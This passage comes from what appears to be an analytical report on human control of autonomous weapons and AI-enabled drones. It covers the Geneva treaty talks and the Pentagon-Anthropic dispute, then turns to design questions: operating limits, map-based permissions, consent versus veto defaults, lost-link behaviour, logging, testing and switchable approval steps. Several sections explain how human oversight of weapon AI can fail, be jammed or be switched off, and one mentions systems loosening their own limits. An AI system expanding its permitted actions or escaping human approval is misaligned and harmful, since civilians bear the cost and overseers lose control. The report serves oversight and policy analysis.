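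The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that troops rely on. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. It wanted access to Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but the company would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. According to the Congressional Research Service, Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged this in two courts. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, an appeals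 court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026).

### Why governments disagree about the word "control"

At the Geneva talks in March 2026, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to the Lieber Institute article, American delegates keep arguing that humanitarian law already demands human judgement where it matters, and that fixed standards of control would hold back the United States against enemies who ignore them. They also argue that responsibility stays with commanders, operators and the people who approve weapons, whatever the machine does.

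American delegates also object that no single threshold can suit every weapon. That is a reasonable objection to a rule that someone must approve every strike, but it hardly applies to the Geneva draft, which requires "context-appropriate" control and so varies just as the American standard does. The Pentagon's directive even has its own limits on time and area. The two texts are closer in substance than the dispute over one word suggests. The bigger difference is that the Pentagon can revise or waive its directive, whereas a treaty would bind the United States until it withdrew.

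The worry that enemies would not follow the same limits is more serious, because a state that kept to strict limits might have to forgo attacks that its opponent would carry out. But states that obey humanitarian law already accept disadvantages of this kind, so critics have to show that the disadvantage from these particular limits would be too great.

Russia has argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and must proceed by consensus, according to Jurist. It also contends that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. That is correct, and the Geneva draft affirms that humanitarian law applies in full, but states disagree about what that law requires for attacks in which nobody chooses the individual target. The ICRC thinks it allows such attacks only under strict limits, while a government that disagrees can launch the drone and claim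 to be obeying the same law.

Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, accepts references to control and human judgement provided that they create no new legal standard. In a United Nations transcript, its delegate says that nobody should read them as requiring "constant direct human control" throughout a weapon's use, and that the expert group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. Few supporters of a treaty are asking for constant control, so Turkey disagrees with them mainly about whether there should be a binding treaty.

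Most governments at the talks took the opposite view, that the laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. They consider the draft good enough to start negotiating from. Brazil said this on behalf of 42 countries in September 2025, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026, more than 70 states shared this position, 66 of them parties to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups.

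Campaigners want more than the draft offers. Stop Killer Robots seeks a prohibition on autonomous weapons aimed at people. The ICRC (2026) wants the same ban and would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. That rule would exclude some lawful targets, such as a farm lorry carrying shells, because software is likely to confuse them with civilian objects.

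### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's later remarks to delegates in a United Nations transcript. The next day, before the text was public, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The report still referred to both control and human judgement, as Turkey's statement shows, but critics thought the group had weakened the requirement in order to get everyone's consent. The Spanish newspaper Público complained in the headline of *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (Morales, 2026) that the agreement defined autonomous weapons but diluted control over them. Magnus Løvold, who works for the disarmament organisation Lex International and favours a treaty, called the report heavily watered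 down and blamed the United States and Russia.

The next decision fell to the convention's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a new protocol over 25 days of meetings in 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). At the conference, a clear majority backed a version of the proposal with a 2028 deadline. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

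Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed every operative part of the proposal as disputed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was then weakened overnight between Friday and Saturday. A "protocol", which would have been binding, became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still provided for negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

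The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk because armies were already using the technology.

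Dropping the word "negotiate" from the mandate probably matters less than the consensus rule, which would still have let Russia refuse the finished treaty in 2028. But a mandate to negotiate would have settled what kind of text the group was writing and made a refusal at the end harder to explain. Without it, two more years of work could produce recommendations not very different from the December 2025 draft.

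States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after CCW talks had produced less than they wanted. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. In 2025 five countries that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving the landmine ban, because they thought they might need the mines.

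## How the requirement shapes the weapon

Engineers have to turn a standard such as "context-appropriate human judgement and control" into software settings, radios and displays, each of which limits the drone in some way. If the drone must be able to fly home after losing contact, it can go only about half as far. If someone must see the target before the drone strikes, it needs either a radio link, which the enemy can jam, or a cable, which adds weight.

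### Operating limits and expected mistakes

Before launch, a commander can limit the area a drone searches, how long it searches, what it may attack and how many attacks it may make. A rough calculation shows how much area and time matter. Let A be the area in square kilometres, D the number of civilian vehicles the drone meets per square kilometre per hour, t the time in hours, and f the share of those vehicles that it wrongly flags as military. The expected number of wrong strikes per flight is then

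A × D × t × f

If a drone searches 4 square kilometres for half an hour, in an area where it meets 3 civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour, it will meet six of them. If it wrongly flags 1 percent, the expected number of wrong strikes is 4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.06 per flight, or about one every 17 flights. If it searches 40 square kilometres for two hours at the same rates, it will meet 240 civilian vehicles, and the expected number of wrong strikes rises to 2.4 per flight.

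Both figures assume that the drone attacks everything it flags and carries enough weapons to do so. A loitering munition, however, can strike only once. If its errors are independent, its chance of flagging at least one civilian vehicle on the longer flight is about 91 percent, but its chance of hitting one is lower because it may find a military truck first. The calculation also assumes that traffic is even, that the drone can search 40 square kilometres as thoroughly as 4, and that the error rate stays at 1 percent. The constant error rate is the least certain of these assumptions, because a larger area is more likely to include a village full of vehicles unlike those in the training images.

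Tight limits do not by themselves make a drone more accurate. Forty short flights, each over 4 square kilometres, add up to the same amount of searching as one long flight over 40, and the expected number of civilian vehicles hit is also the same (40 × 0.06 = 2.4). An army that needed to destroy a fixed number of trucks would therefore hit as many civilian vehicles either way. Small areas help because the commander can choose quiet ones and scouts can check them just before launch. In an area where the drone met one civilian vehicle per square kilometre every two hours, the expected number hit on a short flight would fall from 0.06 to 0.01. But the army misses military trucks outside the area and leaves much of the drone's flying time unused.

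Some semi-autonomous weapons also depend on limits like these. The Department of Defense classes homing munitions as semi-autonomous if the user's procedures make it likely that only the selected target is in view when the weapon's seeker switches on. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour can travel 500 metres during a 30-second missile flight, so the seeker may have to search a circle 500 metres in radius and could pick another truck inside it.

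Limits on a drone are of little use if the drone can loosen them itself. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would bar a system from expanding its permitted actions, targets, area or hours without explicit human authorisation.

### Carey's map

A single set of limits may not suit a whole flight. Michael Carey, who argues that approval of each strike cannot be the main safeguard under heavy jamming, proposes in his Lieber Institute article that the limits change with the drone's position and the time. The scheme works like this:

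1. Testers certify each type of drone and rate how reliably it carries out each program, meaning a set of permitted targets, rules of attack and level of autonomy.
2. Staff officers divide the map into cells and classify each by the risk to civilians and friendly troops.
3. The commander gives each cell a ceiling on autonomy and an expiry time. In an empty cell, a drone with a suitable rating may choose and attack targets by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating may do so, and any other needs direct human control.
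4. The crew loads the map before launch. The drone then switches programs by itself when it crosses a line or reaches a set time. It uses a clock and inertial navigation, which works out position from the drone's own movements, so it needs no radio signal.
5. When a cell's permission expires or the drone crosses its boundary, the drone drops to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new permission.

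A drone on its way to the supply road could hold fire over a village and a friendly platoon, then attack trucks on an otherwise empty stretch of enemy ground until its permission expired. Armies already mark maps in similar ways, with no-fire areas and "kill boxes" that commanders open and close by the hour. After a bad strike, investigators could find out who had classified the map cell and when, and whether the drone's rating was justified.

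The proposal keeps more human approval than Carey's account suggests. In a cell that requires direct human control, a drone that has lost its link cannot attack. A human would therefore still have to approve each strike where the map shows civilians, at least until a drone received a high enough rating.

Carey's precedent is the Aegis system on American warships. The commander selects "doctrines" that give the system more autonomy against some expected threats than others. Carey acknowledges that a warship is an easier case. It moves slowly, mostly defends itself and has a large crew for each weapon system, so someone can change the doctrine when the situation changes. A swarm of attack drones might need a different program for every block of a town, and it may be out of radio contact. Carey's substitute for the ship's commander is the map loaded before launch, which contains only what people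 knew at that point.

Civilians can enter a cell after someone has marked it empty. A car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour crosses a cell 2 kilometres wide in two minutes. The permission's expiry time therefore has to reflect how soon people could arrive, which on an open road may be before the drone does. A second drone watching the road could justify a longer permission if it could pass on a warning. News can also make a permission out of date. At the bridge, a permission that ran until 18:00 would have stayed in force for an hour after the ceasefire began.

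Inertial navigation also drifts when the drone has no outside reference to correct it. If the error grows by 10 metres a minute, after half an hour the drone could be 300 metres from its calculated position. To be sure of attacking only inside a cell 2 kilometres square, it would have to stay 300 metres from every edge, which leaves 49 percent of the cell. Carey answers that engineers can measure drift, and that a drone whose position is too uncertain for a cell should not be certified to act alone there. This is sound, but it would rule out many cheap drones in built-up areas, where the safe cells are small.

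The ratings are harder to get right. If a recogniser makes no mistakes on 300 civilian vehicles in a test, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 1 percent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, they need about 3,000 vehicles without a mistake. The test vehicles also have to resemble the ones in the cell and be seen in similar light, weather and mud.

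Someone must also keep the map up to date. A sector of 100 square kilometres contains 25 cells of 4 square kilometres. Renewing every cell every two hours takes 300 decisions a day, or 25 hours of work at five minutes each. Officers could renew only the cells they planned to use, and Carey expects the number of decisions to stay low enough for people to review them properly. He would also welcome maps drafted by AI once it classifies cells better than people do, as long as people make the final decision. But officers who check a machine's maps are open to the same automation bias as operators who check its targets. The consequences could be worse, because carelessly approving a target causes one wrong strike, while a badly classified cell may cause one for every drone that enters it.

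### Whether silence means yes or no

Designers have to decide what the drone does if its operator doesn't respond during flight. With a human in the loop, the drone needs the operator's consent to attack, so it holds fire if it gets no response. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless the operator vetoes it.

Suppose the software proposes 100 targets, 10 of them wrong. The operator has time to examine 60 percent of the proposals, and refuses 80 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the correct ones among those. The results would be:

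| Default and state of the link | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, link working | 51 | 1.2 |
| Veto, link working | 87 | 5.2 |
| Consent, link jammed | 0 | 0 |
| Veto, link jammed, drone continues | 90 | 10 |

With a working link, the consent default prevents four wrong strikes and 36 correct ones. Fewer correct strikes would often be lost in practice, because a drone can keep following a truck until the operator is free. An army that counts only destroyed trucks will prefer the veto, but one that expects to hold the town afterwards might give up some correct strikes to avoid the wrong ones.

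A drone with a veto default attacks unless its operator stops it. If it carries on after losing contact, enemy jamming can turn it into a weapon with no human control after launch, even though nobody on the drone's own side decided on this.

### What the screen has to show

Operators can recognize and refuse a wrong target only if the screen shows them information suggesting it is wrong. The Department of Defense's directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear information about what they must do, what the system will do by itself and what state it is in. The interface must also provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A screen could meet all these requirements while showing nothing more about the target than an image of a truck with a box drawn around it and a confidence score of 0.91.

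To spot the baker's truck, the operator needs information that the recogniser did not use. This might be a wider picture showing the queue outside the bakery, a recording of where the truck came from, or a layer with the positions of aid convoys and friendly troops. The screen should also show how old each item is. A date next to the outdated intelligence might have prompted someone to question the strike on the Iranian school. Schiff's U.S. Senate bill goes further than the directive here. It would require real-time or near-real-time feedback on the quality and sufficiency of the data the system relied on.

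All this uses radio capacity, which is scarce under jamming. A drone can send a single sharp photograph more easily than continuous video, but a photograph does not show which way the truck is going. Sending anything also gives the enemy a signal to detect. The drones over Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 gave off no signal, which made them harder to find but also meant that nobody could supervise them.

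The operator also needs time to use the information. A countdown should show how much time is left to decide and what will happen when it reaches zero. Without one, an operator who switches between drones with different defaults could assume that ignoring an alert is safe.

### Aborting, and losing the link

The directive requires that people be able to stop an operator-supervised weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but an abort button stops working before the drone reaches its target. If the picture takes one second to arrive, the operator needs three to react and the drone needs two to pull out of its dive, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 167 metres in those six seconds. The operator cannot stop the strike in time if a child steps into the road during that last stretch. A slower or shallower approach would shorten the stretch but give the defenders longer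 to shoot the drone down.

If the link fails altogether, the drone has to follow an instruction that someone chose beforehand:

| Response to a lost link | What the army gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return | About half the range, since the drone needs power for the way back | The enemy may follow it to its crew |
| Wait for the link | Flying time | The battery may run out, or someone may shoot the drone down |
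| Deactivate itself | The drone | Its explosive comes down where a civilian may find it |
| Continue | The chance to call off the attack | It may hit a bystander or, if nobody had chosen a target, something no person selected |

The best response to a lost link can change during one flight. Returning makes sense before anyone has chosen a target. After lock-on, two seconds before impact, continuing may be safer than turning suddenly towards whatever is beside the road. Designers also have to decide how long the signal must be missing before the drone treats the link as lost. If the limit is two seconds, any hill that blocks the signal for that long will end the mission. If it is two minutes, the drone may attack before it responds to the loss.

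The 2023 directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must minimise, but it has no separate rule for a lost link. The 2012 version had one. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost contact, it was not allowed to select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

Schiff's bill would bring the rule back and extend it to autonomous weapons. Terminal guidance would remain legal, because a person had already chosen the target. The wording leaves a possible loophole, since it forbids attacks on "general classes or specific types of targets" that no operator has previously selected. A military lawyer could argue that an operator who enters "military truck" before launch has selected that type, so the drone may hunt for trucks after losing contact. The sentence also covers individual targets, so it seems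 more natural to read it as requiring more than the choice of a type, but Congress could settle the matter by saying so explicitly.

### Checking the flight afterwards

Some oversight is possible even when nobody can contact the drone in the air. *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) describes a procedure in which people set criteria before the flight and check afterwards whether the drone kept to them. The procedure treats the drone as a black box, partly because manufacturers often keep their software secret and partly because the people doing the check may have no technical training.

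The example is an unarmed surveillance drone. Planners first check that they have a map and that the weather will let the camera record. They then set three criteria: the drone must stay inside its area of operations, keep out of a restricted zone, and avoid an area where the enemy could jam it. If they do not know one of the boundaries, they go back and find it before they calculate a route, seek approval and request a drone. After the drone lands, a person compares the route flown with the criteria and the plan, and notes any breach in a debriefing report for the next mission.

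Verdiesen and colleagues simulated the planning and evaluation with Coloured Petri Nets, a notation in which tokens move from one step to the next when set conditions are met. They drew on Dutch military practice and conversations with experts at the Defence Ministry. They call the simulation, which involved no real flights, a "toy example". It shows that people can set criteria before a flight and evaluate them afterwards, though the model leaves out some steps of real mission planning and evaluation. It does not test whether busy officers would follow the procedure or whether the checks would catch important problems. Verdiesen's doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), recommends that an independent researcher evaluate the model.

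An armed drone's route is relatively easy to check, but the drone at the bridge could pass that check and still hit an ambulance, because it could do so without crossing any line on the map. Investigators would also need the pictures the software used, the labels and scores it assigned, the limits in force and a record of what the operator did. Schiff's bill would require records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would make logging a condition of approval for deployment, along with written fallback procedures and a list of the system's known failure modes.

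A loitering munition destroys its own records when it hits something. It can transmit them first, which requires a link, or carry a recorder tough enough to survive, which adds weight and has to be retrieved from enemy territory. A second drone could film the strike from a distance. Encrypting a drone's data keeps it from the enemy, but also from outside investigators, such as those who read the unencrypted data from the Zaporizhzhia drones.

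Logs are also useful when nothing has gone wrong, because they could show how often operators call off a strike in time. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. CSIS wants systematic analysis after each mission, so that armed forces know where a system fails before they give it more autonomy.

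### Testing, and the duties of designers

The directive's testing rules are more detailed than its standard of human judgement. Testers must run realistic trials, look for unanticipated behaviour and try to hack the system. Armed forces must also certify that operators know how the system works and where it fails, and keep reviewing their training.

Testing continues after the weapon enters service. Engineers who change the software must confirm that they have not weakened any critical safety feature. The directive describes a weapon's behaviour as a set of operating states, which for a drone might be searching, following, waiting for approval and diving, and a table of allowed moves between them. A new state needs its own tests, and a change to the table may require retesting the whole weapon. This is a sensible way to think about human control, because in a drone with a consent default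 the only path from "following" to "diving" runs through "waiting for approval", and deleting that step changes one entry in the table.

Outsiders cannot see how well this works. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had needed the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials no longer gave such a plain answer after the 2023 update. One said that the details were not unclassified but that the new rigour was being applied. Liang notes that the Senate draft would assign realistic testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. Senator Gallego credits the directive with ensuring that weapons have geographical limits, an off switch and some resistance to manipulation. Weapons can lack these safeguards in practice if no office has the staff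 to test them.

European Union rules for civil drones, which do not apply to military ones, cover operation, design and traffic separately. Nawaz (2025), in *Towards regulating human oversight*, finds that they define "remote pilot" poorly, treat fully autonomous flights paradoxically and regulate design inadequately. In a 2024 talk, Nawaz argued for bringing designers under the rules more explicitly. Oversight depends on designers because a pilot cannot intervene with a control that the manufacturer left out. Nawaz (2024), in *Regulating Autonomy in Civilian Drones*, also criticises the EU for treating autonomy as all or nothing, when most drones fall in between.

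The Pentagon's directive does better on both points, because it sets requirements for design and treats semi-autonomous and supervised weapons as separate categories. But the EU's rules are binding law, while the Pentagon can waive its own review.

### A consent step that software can remove

Some drones can carry out a whole attack on their own, and a person is involved in the decision only because a setting or an order requires it. Just Security describes weapons that armed forces field as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The Altius, whose operator makes the final decision, may be one of them.

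A human oversight step that can be switched off protects people from the software's mistakes as well as a permanent one does, as long as it stays on. But it offers little protection against a change of mind, because a commander whose links keep failing and whose troops are under attack has strong reasons to switch it off. Foreign governments cannot rely on it either, because they cannot see whether it is on.

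The human approval step is harder to remove when doing so takes more people and work. An operator might be able to choose autonomous mode from a menu, or the drone might need a code from a higher headquarters, which would involve a second person in the decision and leave a record of who allowed it. American nuclear weapons have had locks of this kind since the 1960s. Designers could go further and build a drone whose warhead arms only after it receives a coded approval for that strike. Carey mentions engineers who build life-saving military drones with limits that hold "regardless of received instructions", but would apply the idea to areas and times.

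The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion article published in the last week of the 90 days allowed for updating the directive, calls for "hardcoding human control". An army would resist a hard-coded consent step mainly because it would make a drone useless whenever its link failed. The extra parts may also cost too much for cheap drones. Armed forces would probably want to hold the keys themselves, especially in the United States, where the June memorandum is meant to prevent companies from disabling AI that troops depend on.

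The directive gives the American version of the step some protection. It treats turning a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one as a modification that normally requires senior approval, so a commander may not do it alone. This protection works only if people follow the procedure or get caught when they don't, so the logs should record every change of mode as well as every strike.

Even a hardware lock would only slow down an army that had decided to remove it. Within a few months in 2025, Russia stopped fitting modems to its V2U drones.
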